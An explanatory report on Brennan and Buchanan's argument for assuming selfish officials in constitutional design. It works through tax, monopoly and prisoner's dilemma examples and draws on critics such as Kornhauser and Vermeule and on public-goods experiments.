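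This is sensible, because she wants the contract to protect her if the builder's interests conflict with hers. To test whether a term would protect her, she has to imagine a builder who would break his word if he gained by it, since one who would do the right thing anyway would do it with or without the term. She can therefore draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue and still trust the man she has hired.

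Brennan and Buchanan apply the same reasoning to political rules, which people want partly as a way to turn private interest to the benefit of others. An analyst who supposes everybody is naturally cooperative removes "the whole problem by assumption". Similarly, Adam Smith's butcher may be fond of his customers, but they would get their meat even if he were not, so an economist assessing the market can ignore his feelings.

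This is a good argument about how to test a rule, but a weaker one about which rule to adopt. Many terms in a contract affect honest builders as well. A clause forbidding any change to the plans without written consent stops a rogue from substituting cheap timber, but it also stops an honest builder who hits rock from moving a drain while the client is away. Whether the client should want the clause depends on how costly such delays are and how likely she is to have hired a rogue.

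Brennan and Buchanan leave some room for this. They say that whether a contract is worth drawing up depends on its cost, and that institutions for channelling self-interest would matter less if people cared about others in nearly everything they did. So although their method excludes the facts about motives, those facts still matter in deciding how much a safeguard is worth. They answer the worry about hampering honest people with a separate argument, that harm grows faster than misconduct.

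### A government that maximises revenue

Five years earlier, Brennan and Buchanan had used the supposition in *The Power to Tax*, which models government as Leviathan, a revenue maximiser. Officials pursuing their own ends may together push revenue towards its maximum without any of them intending it, just as traders in a market can serve the public without intending to. Revenue is a proxy for the money that officials can use as they like. If they must spend a share α of revenue R on services that citizens want, they have S = (1 − α)R left over. As long as α is fixed and below 1, maximising R also maximises S.

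Much of the usual advice about taxes no longer holds if the government is of this kind. Suppose people buy 100 − t units of a good when the tax is t per unit, so that revenue is t(100 − t). A tax of 50 raises the most, 2,500. If the constitution lets the government tax a second such good, with independent demand, the maximum is 5,000. Suppose also that a citizen wants the government to spend 2,500. The standard advice is to tax both goods lightly, because taxes deter people from buying things they value at more than their cost. Economists call the resulting loss the excess burden, which here is ½t² for each good taxed.

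| What the government may tax, and how it behaves | Tax on each good | Revenue | Excess burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good; raises 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Two goods; stops at 2,500 | 14.6 | 2,500 | 214 |
| Two goods; raises all it can | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

If the government stops at 2,500, taxing both goods cuts the excess burden from 1,250 to 214. If it raises all it can, taxing both doubles the excess burden and takes another 2,500 that the citizen never wanted to pay. If she supposes the worst, she will therefore prefer the narrower tax base. The same reasoning counts against the lump-sum tax, a fixed charge that nobody can reduce by behaving differently. Economists usually treat it as the ideal because it has no excess burden, but Brennan and Buchanan point out that it leaves people no way to escape a greedy government. They even recommend building some loopholes into a tax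 constitution.

An obvious objection is that governments have no single aim and that policy has no consistent direction. Brennan and Buchanan find this plausible, but reply that citizens would want limits on such a government too. In partial defence of their own model, they point to the growth of American public spending from 7 per cent of national output in 1902 to well over 30 per cent in 1970. They admit that this does not prove that government had become too big, since voters may have wanted more of it. The spending figures are also evidence about how governments actually behave, which they say elsewhere in the book that their argument does not need.

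### Musgrave and the tiger

Richard Musgrave, a leading public finance economist, refused to suppose that people in government were knaves. Farrant and Paganelli quote him as preferring to draw on "people's capacity to serve as responsible members of the community". They also repeat Buchanan's story of asking Musgrave at a conference whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. According to Buchanan, Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass.

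The story is funny because tigers do not eat grass, but officials do sometimes serve the public. Farrant and Paganelli present Musgrave as treating officials more or less as angels, although in the 1997 passage they quote, he says only that civil servants may be public-spirited as well as selfish. Buchanan could accept this and still want the muzzle, since a citizen does not know which sort of official she will get. Musgrave could then ask how much good the official would have done without it. Choosing a model of motives does not settle this, because it depends on what is lost by restraining officials and how often they would abuse their freedom.

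### Kornhauser's case for several theories

In one approach Kornhauser describes, a designer works out how an institution would perform under each of several theories of behaviour, then weights each result by how likely she thinks the theory is. In the tax example, the wider base saves about 1,036 in excess burden if the government stops at 2,500. If the government raises all it can and wastes the surplus, the wider base costs 3,750, with 2,500 in extra tax and 1,250 in extra burden. The wider base is therefore better on average if the chance of such a government is below about 22 per cent.

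The answer changes if the citizen thinks she might hold office herself, a possibility that Brennan and Buchanan take seriously. If officials keep the surplus instead of wasting it, and she counts their gains equally with taxpayers' losses, the extra tax cancels out, leaving only the extra burden of 1,250. The wider base is then better up to a chance of about 45 per cent. Brennan and Buchanan would add that people waste resources competing for such profitable offices, which brings the figure back down.

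Kornhauser also denies that self-interest is the worst case. Malicious officials would do more harm than selfish ones, and arbitrary ones probably would too. Anyone preparing for the worst should therefore assume something worse than homo economicus. A defender can reply with Hume's reason for the maxim, that private interest gives the designer a means of governing people. A fine may deter someone who wants to be rich, but not someone who wants to do damage whatever the penalty. The knave may be roughly the worst person whom incentives can control, though designing for him gives little protection against a malicious official.

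His most awkward charge is that institutions built for selfish people may work badly for better ones. A butcher who gives his meat away, for example, distorts the prices that other people use to judge what meat costs to produce. A stronger example is a 1998 model by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, which Kornhauser summarises. In it, a panel of judges has to decide a case. If each judge cares only about voting with the panel's final decision, no procedure guarantees the best result. If they care only about getting the case right, they may still reach a worse result. But if they want the right decision and also want the panel to accept their opinions, some procedure makes the best result the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which no judge would gain by changing course alone. An analyst who assumed that judges are purely selfish would miss this procedure.

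Kornhauser's version of the prisoner's dilemma is less damaging. He shows that two prisoners who care only about each other's sentences will both stay silent, whereas selfish prisoners would both confess. Results therefore depend on motives, but the altruists do better than the selfish prisoners, so the example doesn't show good people spoiling a good institution.

Brennan and Buchanan have a reasonable reply to the idea of weighting theories by their likelihood. The evidence is hard to use because it shows how people behaved under existing rules, and new rules may produce conduct that nobody has yet seen. This matters most for a constitution meant to last for generations. Kornhauser is thinking more of a particular country choosing its institutions now, where designers know more about the people involved. He notes that designers can also use established patterns, such as the tendency of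 single-member districts to produce two main parties, without any theory of motives. He counts Brennan as a partial convert because he reads Brennan's 2000 book with Hamlin as a rejection of the 1985 position.

If nobody knows how likely each motive is, that is at least as good a reason to consider several motives as to consider only selfishness. To justify giving selfishness more weight, Brennan and Buchanan have to show that trusting people too much does more harm than trusting them too little.

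## Why the worst conduct counts for more than the average

Brennan and Buchanan argue that too much trust does more harm than too little because harm grows faster than misconduct. In their view, anyone who judges rules by imagining the average official in charge will underestimate the damage and choose rules that are too loose. They make this case in the fifth part of their chapter on motives, which Econlib publishes in full.

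Brennan and Buchanan call the resulting caution quasi-risk aversion. A person who is risk-averse in the ordinary sense might take a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, although the toss is worth $50 on average. Brennan and Buchanan assume that citizens are risk-neutral and would toss the coin. These citizens look cautious when they choose rules only because the harm an official does is not proportional to how badly he behaves.

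### Why losses rise at an increasing rate

The argument holds only if people value rules for the goods and services the rules help to provide, those goods cost something to produce, and demand curves slope downwards, meaning that people value each extra unit of a good less than the one before.

Suppose a firm or government agency provides less of something than people would pay for. People lose little from the first few units withheld, because they valued those units at barely more than their cost. As the shortage grows, they lose units they valued much more, so each further unit withheld does more harm than the last.

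Harm that rises in this way is a convex function of misconduct. A function f is convex if, for any two values x and y and any share λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

The harm two officials do, on average, can exceed the harm that their average conduct would do. Suppose harm is the square of misconduct. An official who scores 0 for misconduct does no harm and one who scores 10 does 100, which averages 50. An official who scored 5 would do only 25.

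### The monopoly example

Brennan and Buchanan apply this to monopolies. Economists usually assume that a monopolist charges the most profitable price, but a real one may charge less, perhaps to keep rivals out of the market, or from inertia or public spirit. Brennan and Buchanan suppose that half of all monopolists maximise profit and the other half charge the price that competition would have produced. They make the argument with diagrams, but invented numbers make it easier to follow.

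Let the demand for a good be p = 100 − q, where p is the price and q the quantity sold, and let each unit cost 20 to make. A public-spirited firm charges 20 and sells 80 units. Everyone who values a unit at more than its cost gets one, so there is no loss. A profit maximiser earns (p − 20)q, or (80 − q)q, which is highest when it sells 40 units at a price of 60. Its customers go without another 40 units that they valued at between 20 and 60 each. The loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. For any output q up to 80, it is

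W(q) = ½(80 − q)².

With half the firms of each kind, average output is 60. That is a sensible forecast of the output of a monopolist picked at random, but using it to estimate the harm monopolies do understates that harm. Half the firms cause a loss of 800 and half cause none, so the average loss is 400, whereas the loss at the average output, W(60), is only 200.

A firm that cuts output from 60 units to 40 adds 600 to the loss, while one that raises it from 60 to 80 removes only 200. This is what Brennan and Buchanan mean when they say that bad conduct does disproportionate harm. The result also holds when the demand curve isn't straight. Each further unit withheld adds to the loss the difference between its value to a customer and its cost of production, and that difference widens as output falls, as long as demand slopes downwards and the cost of a unit does not fall as output rises.

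The argument depends on people differing from one another. The average loss of 400 is the 200 that average conduct would cause, plus another 200 from half the variance of output (the variance, or average squared distance from 60, is 400). If every monopolist sold 60 units, the variance would be zero and the average loss would equal the loss from average conduct. The argument therefore gives no reason for extra caution about officials who are all equally and mildly selfish.

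### How cynical the model should be

An analyst who still wants one imaginary monopolist to represent all of them should choose one that causes a loss of 400. Solving ½(80 − q)² = 400 gives an output of about 51.7. Brennan and Buchanan point out that a model chosen this way is "systematically more cynical" than observed conduct would suggest.

The same calculation works for any mix. If a share k of monopolists maximise profit, the average loss is 800k, which is the loss a single firm causes by selling 40√k units too few. A full profit maximiser sells 40 too few, so the right single model lies √k of the way from public spirit to complete self-interest, or 71 per cent of the way when half the firms are selfish.

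| Share of profit maximisers | Average output | Loss at average output | True average loss | Loss if all maximised profit | Output of the right single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 8 | 80 | 800 | 67.4 |
| 25% | 70 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 60.0 |
| 50% | 60 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 51.7 |
| 90% | 44 | 648 | 720 | 800 | 42.1 |

The table supports their criticism of average conduct as a guide. When one firm in ten is selfish, a calculation based on the average firm gives a tenth of the true loss, while assuming that every firm is selfish gives ten times the true loss. In this example, the two methods always err in opposite directions by the same factor, 1/k, where k is the selfish share of firms. In units of loss, the cynical assumption is always further from the truth. With an even mix, its estimate is 400 too high, while the estimate from the average firm is 200 too low.

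So the argument supports a model of people as more selfish than they are on average, but it supports full homo economicus only if almost everyone is selfish. Brennan and Buchanan draw inconsistent conclusions from it. In the summary at the end of their chapter, they say that citizens should assume conduct with worse results than the record shows on average, which follows from the example. In the section itself, they quote Hume's maxim and say that homo economicus can be used even when the record shows more public spirit than it allows for, which the example does not justify.

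Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, goes further and rejects all four existing defences of homo economicus, including what he calls the "increasing costs argument". He concludes that researchers in constitutional political economy are not justified in using the model without a better defence. His conclusion about full homo economicus agrees with the arithmetic above, but a reader can accept it and still learn from the monopoly example not to judge rules by the average official.

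### Averaging the harm directly

A designer who knows the mix of types doesn't need an imaginary person. If half the firms each cause a loss of 800 and the rest cause none, she can calculate the average loss of 400 directly. To find the imaginary firm that sells 51.7 units, she would already have to know that average.

The imaginary firm can also mislead her once the rules change. Suppose she considers capping the price at 40. Each profit maximiser would then sell 60 units and cause a loss of 200, while public-spirited firms would not change their behaviour.

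| Model of the firms | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm sells the average, 60 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Every firm sells 51.7 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Every firm maximises profit | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| The true mix, half and half | 400 | 100 | 300 |

The average firm already charges 40, so a designer who relied on it would think the cap useless. This illustrates Brennan and Buchanan's warning that models fitted to average conduct are biased towards "inadequate constraints". But no single model gives the correct saving, not even the one adjusted to give the correct loss without a cap. With that adjusted model, the designer would wrongly reject the cap if enforcing it cost 250 per firm. She would wrongly accept it at a cost of 500 if she assumed that every firm maximises profit.

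The designer often will not know what share of people, k, is selfish. If she is risk-neutral, she can use her best estimate of k, because the average loss, 800k, is proportional to it. If she thinks the selfish share is equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent, she should use 40 per cent and expect a loss of 320.

She does need some facts for the argument from quasi-risk aversion, unlike for the contract argument, in which a client supposes that her builder is a rogue simply to test the terms. Kirchgässner (2014), in *The role of homo oeconomicus in the political economy of James Buchanan*, explains that Buchanan insisted on a narrow model of self-interest for methodological reasons, as the way to compare rules and prevent abuses of power. In empirical research Buchanan accepted a broader model, and he allowed that people might care more about others in politics than in markets. A purely methodological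 defence may be enough for the contract argument, but the size of the correction for quasi-risk aversion depends on facts about how many officials are selfish, how much they differ, and how quickly harm rises.

### Harm that does not accelerate

Some misconduct does harm in proportion to its size. A minister who steals $2 million costs the public about twice as much as one who steals $1 million. If half of ministers steal $2 million and half steal nothing, the average harm is about the same as if every minister stole $1 million, so the average theft is enough to estimate the harm.

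With other kinds of misconduct, the first offence does most of the damage. Suppose leaking a list of secret agents once does 90 units of harm, and leaking it again to someone else brings the total to 100. If half the officers with access leak it twice and half never do, the average officer leaks it once. A designer who judged by that officer would expect 90 units of harm from each, which overstates the true average of 50.

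Whether harm accelerates can also depend on whose losses count. The loss of 800 leaves out the profit maximiser's earnings of 1,600, because the owner receives what customers overpay. Someone who is only ever a customer loses both amounts, a total of 2,400. She would lose 1,400 to the average firm, which sells 60 units. With half the firms of each kind, her average loss is only 1,200, so the average firm overstates her expected loss instead of understating it.

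Brennan and Buchanan include the monopolists' gains in their measure of loss. This makes sense behind a veil of uncertainty, where nobody knows who will own the monopoly. It makes less sense if rivals have used up the profit competing for the monopoly, because then nobody has gained what the customers lost.

The argument requires a scale for conduct that is separate from the harm it does. Output is a natural scale for a monopolist, but it is harder to say what conduct would fall halfway between a corrupt judge's and an honest one's. Without a scale, there is no average judge whose harm could be compared with the average harm judges do. In such cases a designer can still estimate how much harm each sort of judge does and how common each sort is.

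### The cost of tying good hands

The analysis so far covers only how much harm selfish people do. But a strict rule also constrains good officials, as the balanced-budget amendment might have done. Brennan and Buchanan say a complete analysis must include this drawback, although they take no position on whether governments can steady the economy even in theory.

A simple calculation puts the two sides together. Suppose a share k of officials are knaves who would use some discretion to do harm H, and the rest would use it to do good worth B. Removing the discretion prevents the harm and gives up the good. On average this is worthwhile if kH is greater than (1 − k)B, which means

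k > B/(B + H).

Suppose a knave would use a discretion to do 800 worth of harm, and a good official would use it to do 100 worth of good. The designer should then remove the discretion if more than one in nine officials (100/900, or about 11 per cent) are knaves, even if the great majority would use it well. This is a strong argument for suspicious design, and it does not assume that officials are worse than they are.

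The threshold rises with the good that officials can do. If B is also 800, the rule is worthwhile only if more than half of officials are knaves, and if B is 3,200, only if more than four-fifths are. The convexity argument does not rule out such values, because it compares equal departures from average conduct, for better and for worse, whereas B and H compare discretion with its absence. For example, the good a government can do with borrowed money during a depression may exceed the harm a spendthrift government can do in an ordinary year.

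Assuming everyone is a knave amounts to setting k at 1. The good that officials might have done then drops out of the calculation, however large it is, and any rule that prevents some harm looks worthwhile. Brennan and Buchanan admit that homo economicus "is not innocent" because it tips the balance towards giving politicians less discretion. They had objected that assuming everybody is cooperative removes the problem that rules exist to solve, but assuming everybody is a knave has a similar flaw, since it ignores the main drawback of rules, which is the good they stop officials from doing.

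This matters most in choosing between a strict rule and a more flexible one. Suppose the drafters of the amendment could let a large majority suspend the limit in a slump, and that this flexible version would prevent three-quarters of the harm and give up only a quarter of the good. With H at 800 and B at 100, the flexible version is better than no limit if more than 4 per cent of governments are knavish, and the strict version is better than the flexible one only if more than 27 per cent are. Between those figures the flexible version is best, but a designer who assumes that every government is knavish will always choose the strict one.

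Convexity can also be a reason for discretion. If the harm of a slump rises with the square of lost output, a budget rule that turns a 2 per cent loss into a 4 per cent loss makes the slump four times as harmful. The assumption that people value the first missing units of a good least applies equally whether a selfish government withholds the good or a rule forbids a well-meaning government to provide it. A citizen should therefore be as cautious about rare but severe slumps as about rare but very wasteful governments.

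*Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)* makes the related argument that the recommendations in *The Power to Tax* hold only under "extremely unrealistic assumptions". The earlier comparison of tax bases supports this argument, since the better base depended on how likely a greedy government was.

### Vermeule on designing for the worst case

In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his 2014 book on constitutional risk, the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule separates two reasons for following Hume's maxim. The first, which he credits to Brennan and Buchanan, is that designers who have some idea of how common knaves are can give extra weight to the disproportionate harm knaves do. The second applies when designers have no basis for any estimate. They may then want the rule whose worst possible result is least bad, an approach decision theorists call maximin, short for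 maximising the minimum. Maximin leads designers to suppose that everyone is a knave, but it ignores how likely the worst result is, so the risk-neutral chooser in the quasi-risk argument would not use it.

Opponents of the American constitution of 1787 sometimes judged it by the worst that rulers might do under it. One of them, writing as Brutus, proposed that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. Taken literally, this would rule out an army, taxes and probably courts. Vermeule quotes a complaint from the Virginia debates that the opposition objected to "possibilities with no consideration of probabilities". Supporters sometimes reasoned the same way. In Pennsylvania, James Wilson defended the document by saying that its framers had been obliged to guard against possibilities as well as probabilities.

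In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the next chapter of the book, Vermeule finds the strongest objections to this approach in the newspaper essays that Madison and Alexander Hamilton wrote in support of the constitution. In *The Federalist 41*, Madison observes that any power to promote public happiness involves "a discretion which may be misapplied and abused". Vermeule takes this to mean that the best amount of abuse is greater than zero, because a constitution that prevented all abuse would also prevent too much good. Under the threshold formula, citizens should likewise grant the discretion when k is below B/(B + H), even though they know that some officials will abuse it.

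The dispute about a standing army shows several ways a precaution can go wrong. Brutus and others wanted to forbid one in peacetime because rulers might turn it against the people. Hamilton replied that the ban would leave the country open to invasion, a loss of the same kind as B. He added that rulers would ignore the ban in an emergency, as Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had when they raised troops against rebellions, so it might not prevent H. He also argued that if fear of a national army led Americans to reject the constitution, the separate states would arm against one another and end up with several standing armies.

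The constitution did not ban standing armies, and Vermeule notes that a standing army did not become a regular feature of federal government until after the Civil War. He suggests that a ban was unnecessary. This is some evidence that supporters of a ban overestimated the danger, though one country's good luck is not enough to establish how large the risk was.

Hamilton's point about rival armies is the most damaging to maximin. If a precaution can itself cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, the worst possible result is the same with or without it, so maximin cannot help anyone choose. Vermeule's modern example is the separation of powers. Designers divide power between a president and a legislature partly to prevent dictatorship, but the resulting deadlock may make people so desperate for reform that they accept a dictator. Some scholars see this pattern in Latin America, while others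 reply that unstable countries were more likely to adopt presidential systems in the first place. Vermeule accepts that the evidence is uncertain, but his objection only requires the risk to be possible, because maximin ignores probabilities.

A precaution might also change k. In *Trusting Constitutions*, Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) call the claim that harm accelerates the "convexity assumption", and object that designing for the worst case overlooks how distrustful laws can crowd out civic virtue. Vermeule raises the same possibility. If strict rules do raise the share of knaves, a designer has to subtract the extra harm from the harm the rules prevent.

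In place of maximin, Vermeule recommends what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "mature position", which is to weigh the dangers of acting against those of not acting and take only the precautions that do more good than harm. He applies it to an American appeals court's ruling on temporary appointments. The constitution lets the president fill vacancies without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess. To prevent abuse of this power, the court barred presidents from using it during any break within a session. Vermeule objects that the ruling could leave important offices empty for long periods. He suggests allowing such appointments in breaks longer than three days, or longer than about ten, which would still rule them out during very short breaks such as lunch.

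He concedes that the mature position may look banal, since hardly anyone opposes weighing all the risks. It also leaves a designer to find the values of k, H and B for herself. But it is compatible with the sound part of Brennan and Buchanan's argument. A designer who weighs all the risks must still measure the harm knaves do, and she will measure it badly if she looks only at the average official.

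A defender of worst-case rules might answer that designers cannot be trusted to weigh risks fairly. People who have lived under decent governments may be too optimistic about the next one, and erring towards suspicion would correct for this. Vermeule replies that designers can also be too pessimistic. People often write constitutions just after a notorious abuse of power, when they are likely to exaggerate the danger of another and overlook the drawbacks of the new safeguards. He accepts that a strict precaution may still be best in a particular area, provided that its supporters have considered the biases on both sides. Turley, who reviewed the book for the *University of Chicago Law Review*, remained unpersuaded that precautionary rules should be abandoned.

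## How selfish conduct spreads and who seeks power

Whether to remove an official's discretion depends on k, the share of officials who are knaves, and so far this report has treated k as a fixed fact about people. Brennan and Buchanan give two reasons why more people in power may behave like knaves than the character of the population would suggest. Decent people may act selfishly to protect themselves, and those who most want power may be those who would misuse it. They discuss both under the heading "Gresham's law in politics", after the old observation that bad money drives out good. When debased and sound coins have the same face value, people spend the debased ones and keep the sound ones.

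### Decent people among strangers

The argument about self-protection comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *De Cive* (1642) that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, honest people could not tell them apart and would have to suspect everybody. Brennan and Buchanan note that this could be just another version of quasi-risk aversion, but they prefer a stronger reading, in which a few self-seekers change how everyone else behaves.

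They first adapt a theory by the economist Gary Becker about how generosity spreads. Suppose A gives B 25 cents of every dollar A receives. If B can bring A more than $4 by spending a dollar, B will get more than a dollar back, so even a selfish B has a reason to help A. But selfish people lose this reason to help once people like A become rare or hard to recognise.

Malice can spread in a similar way. Suppose M enjoys hurting N and spends a fifth of his income on it, doing a dollar's worth of harm for each dollar he spends. Each dollar N takes from M then saves N 20 cents of harm. If N can't tell who is malicious, he may start making strangers poorer as a precaution. But if only one stranger in twenty is like M, taking a dollar from a stranger saves N one cent on average, so N will do it only if it costs him less than a cent. Brennan and Buchanan then turn to a case they consider more plausible,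 in which some people are selfish and the rest are mildly altruistic.

### How many partners must cooperate

They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they label Matrix 4.1. The payoffs are in dollars, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −20, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −20 | 0, 0 |

Two players who care only about money will both defect and get nothing. Defecting leaves A only $1 better off than cooperating if B cooperates, but $20 better off if B defects, so most of the reason to defect is self-defence.

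Now suppose that A values each dollar B receives at ten cents. A is not generous enough to give money away, since each dollar given would bring him only ten cents' worth of satisfaction. But defecting when B cooperates gains A $1 and costs B $24, which A feels as a loss of $2.40. Adding a tenth of B's payoff to A's own gives Matrix 4.2, which lists only what each outcome is worth to A.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
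|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4.4 | −19.5 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 0 |

A now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p, he should cooperate when

4.4p − 19.5(1 − p) > 3p,

which means p > 19.5/20.9, or about 93.3 per cent.

Brennan and Buchanan put the share of cooperative partners A needs before he will cooperate at 90 per cent, which is slightly too low. At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.01 to him and defecting 2.70, so he still defects. He needs about 14 cooperative partners in every 15. In a town where 80 per cent of people are mildly altruistic and everyone knows it, the altruists would all behave as if they were selfish.

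Even a town of altruists could end up this way. If each expects the others to defect, each does better by defecting too, because defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −19.5. A large enough majority of altruists makes cooperation possible, but they also have to expect one another to cooperate.

The threshold is high partly because A's altruism is weak. If he values a dollar for B at w dollars of his own, the same calculation gives a threshold of (20 − 5w)/(19 + 19w).

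| Value A places on B's dollar | Share of partners who must cooperate |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 99% |
| 10 cents | 93% |
| 25 cents | 79% |
| 50 cents | 61% |
| $1 | 39% |

Below about four cents, A always defects. At the other end, a person who cared about strangers as much as himself would cooperate even if most of them did not. Whether a few selfish people can corrupt everybody else therefore depends on how much the others care and how badly a trusting person can be hurt.

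The matrices also show what kind of rule would solve the problem. With a $5 fine for defecting, a mild altruist cooperates if he expects at least 70 per cent of partners to do so, and a purely selfish player cooperates if he expects 79 per cent to. The fine must exceed $20 to make a selfish player cooperate with someone he expects to defect. A light fine can therefore be enough in a fairly decent population, because it reassures people who already want to cooperate. A designer who assumed that everyone was selfish and expected others to defect would choose a fine above $20.

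Brennan and Buchanan conclude that rules should be designed with homo economicus in mind, though partly out of concern for altruism. They call public-spirited motives "delicate flowers", which may need institutions that do not depend on them. This argument supports protecting decent people from exploitation, but it does not show that the protection must be strong enough to control a society of knaves.

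### Many partners

Brennan and Buchanan think the problem is worse in larger groups. Suppose A faces ten partners at once and has to treat them all alike. If he cooperates, he earns $40 when all ten do the same, but only $16 when one defects, and he loses $8 when two defect.

In this model, larger groups are more fragile only if one defector can ruin the whole venture. In that case, if each of ten partners independently has a 93.3 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all ten will is only about 50 per cent. To be 93.3 per cent sure of all ten, A would need each of them to be 99.3 per cent reliable. If A is instead playing ten separate games, with a separate loss in each, the threshold stays at 93.3 per cent however many partners he has.

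Brennan and Buchanan add that resentment may do further damage. If A keeps cooperating, nine of his partners may at first cooperate too and earn $4 each. They then see the tenth earn $5 by exploiting him. Some of the nine may feel entitled to $5 as well and stop cooperating, even though they were content with $4 before.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

Economists have studied this kind of behaviour in public-goods experiments. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. If everybody gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave. A student who gave all 20 while the others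 gave nothing was left with eight.

In one part of the experiment, the students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Their answers affected their pay, so pretending to be generous cost them money. Fischbacher and Gächter classed 55 per cent as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23 per cent as free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 12 per cent gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point and less beyond it, and 10 per cent fitted no pattern.

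Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of the original version of this experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the main pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. This is good evidence for Brennan and Buchanan's assumption that most people's generosity depends on what they expect from others.

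The Zurich students also played ten rounds, with Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffling the groups each time. They gave about eight tokens on average in the first round, and contributions then fell in all six sessions. By the end, most were behaving much like free riders, although only a minority had shown purely selfish preferences. Brennan and Buchanan predicted roughly this outcome.

Fischbacher and Gächter give a different cause. Most conditional cooperators wanted to give a little less than everyone else. When they did, the average fell, so they expected less in the next round and gave less again. In computer simulations, contributions held steady if everyone exactly matched what they expected from others, but declined when the simulated players followed the students' real preferences. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but are not needed for it.

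The students' average schedule was to give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave. If everyone followed it and expected others to repeat their last contribution, average contributions would fall from eight tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, and eventually settle at about 1.7. The schedule includes the free riders' zeros. Excluding them raises the final figure to about 2.8 tokens, so most of the decline remains. Rules that only catch or exclude the selfish minority would therefore not keep contributions up in this game.

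Hobbes's suspicion also had less effect at the start than one might expect from Matrix 4.2. Nearly a quarter of the students were free riders, and the matrix allows for only about 7 per cent of partners defecting, yet the students began by giving two-fifths of their tokens. This suggests that many people will take a moderate risk on strangers and withdraw only after being disappointed. It doesn't directly refute the matrix, because trusting the wrong people did much less harm in Zurich than it does in the matrix.

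De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) provide better evidence, in *One bad apple?*, that selfish people affect how others behave. They identified each participant's type beforehand and then chose who went into each group. Selfish members gave less and also led conditional cooperators to give less, and this second effect grew with the number of selfish members. Telling participants about the mix of types in their group did not change these results. That information should have mattered if people were holding back mainly because they feared hidden free riders, so they may have been reacting to what others actually gave.

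Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, dispute the usual interpretation of these games. They compared rates of decline across 237 public-goods games and concluded that many players start out confused about how to make money and gradually learn to give less. If so, the early contributions were mistakes, and much of the decline is not a loss of virtue. Fischbacher and Gächter had tried to rule out confusion by requiring every student to answer ten questions about the game correctly before starting. They also cite an earlier experiment in which contributions recovered when the game restarted, which is hard to explain if players had only learned that giving loses them money.

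Cooperation does not always decline. *Sustained Cooperation in a Public Good Game* (Cartwright and Singh, 2025) reports an experiment in Guyana in which cooperation held up and even rose, contrary to the usual results from Europe, North America and Asia. One exception does not overturn the general pattern, but it is a reason not to call the pattern a law.

The evidence on group size is less favourable to Brennan and Buchanan. *Data for: Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* describes an online experiment with 1,110 members of the general public in groups of 10, 40 and 100. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 per cent, and a fourfold increase raised it by 6 per cent. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, in *Cooperation in small groups*, found that the effect of group size depends on how much each member gets back from a contribution. When this return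 was low, groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four. When it was high, larger groups cooperated less, and pairs cooperated most.

In these public-goods games, unlike in the ten-partner example, a free rider withholds his own contribution but leaves everyone else's intact. Each token given also benefits more people in a larger group, because the return per member is fixed. Brennan and Buchanan's warning applies better where a single defector can do serious damage, as when one official leaks a secret that a hundred others have kept.

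### The auction for power

Brennan and Buchanan's other argument is about selection, or how an institution affects which kinds of people come to hold its positions. They mention Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, but they leave aside power's psychological effects and ask who would seek it.

Brennan and Buchanan compare competition for political office to a government's auction of a monopoly. The person who expects to make the most from the monopoly can afford to bid the most, and that is likely to be the person who intends to exploit it most fully. Similarly, they expect political office to go to those who value power most.

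The earlier monopoly example illustrates how strong this effect could be. A profit maximiser there earns 1,600 and a public-spirited firm earns nothing. Suppose that one potential bidder in ten is a profit maximiser and that ten randomly chosen bidders come to the auction. The chance that at least one of them is a profit maximiser is about 65 per cent, and if there is one, he wins. Selection has raised k from 10 per cent to 65 per cent without changing anybody's character. If good officials would do as much good with some discretion as knaves would do harm, citizens should grant that discretion when k is 10 per cent but refuse it when k is 65 per cent.

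A public-spirited bidder might also pay to keep the profit maximiser out. The monopoly would cost its customers a total of 2,400, so someone who valued each dollar of their loss at ten cents would bid up to 240. He would have to value each dollar at more than 67 cents to outbid the profit maximiser. Brennan and Buchanan have this difficulty in mind when they ask whether public-interest motives are "sufficiently passionate" to make people fight for office.

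### Offices that nobody auctions

The comparison holds only if office gives its holder real discretion, the people who would misuse that discretion want it more than others do, and wanting it more makes them more likely to get it. The third condition is the most doubtful. Candidates do something like bidding when they spend money and years of effort on winning office, but voters, parties and appointment boards choose among them and can reject those who want office most.

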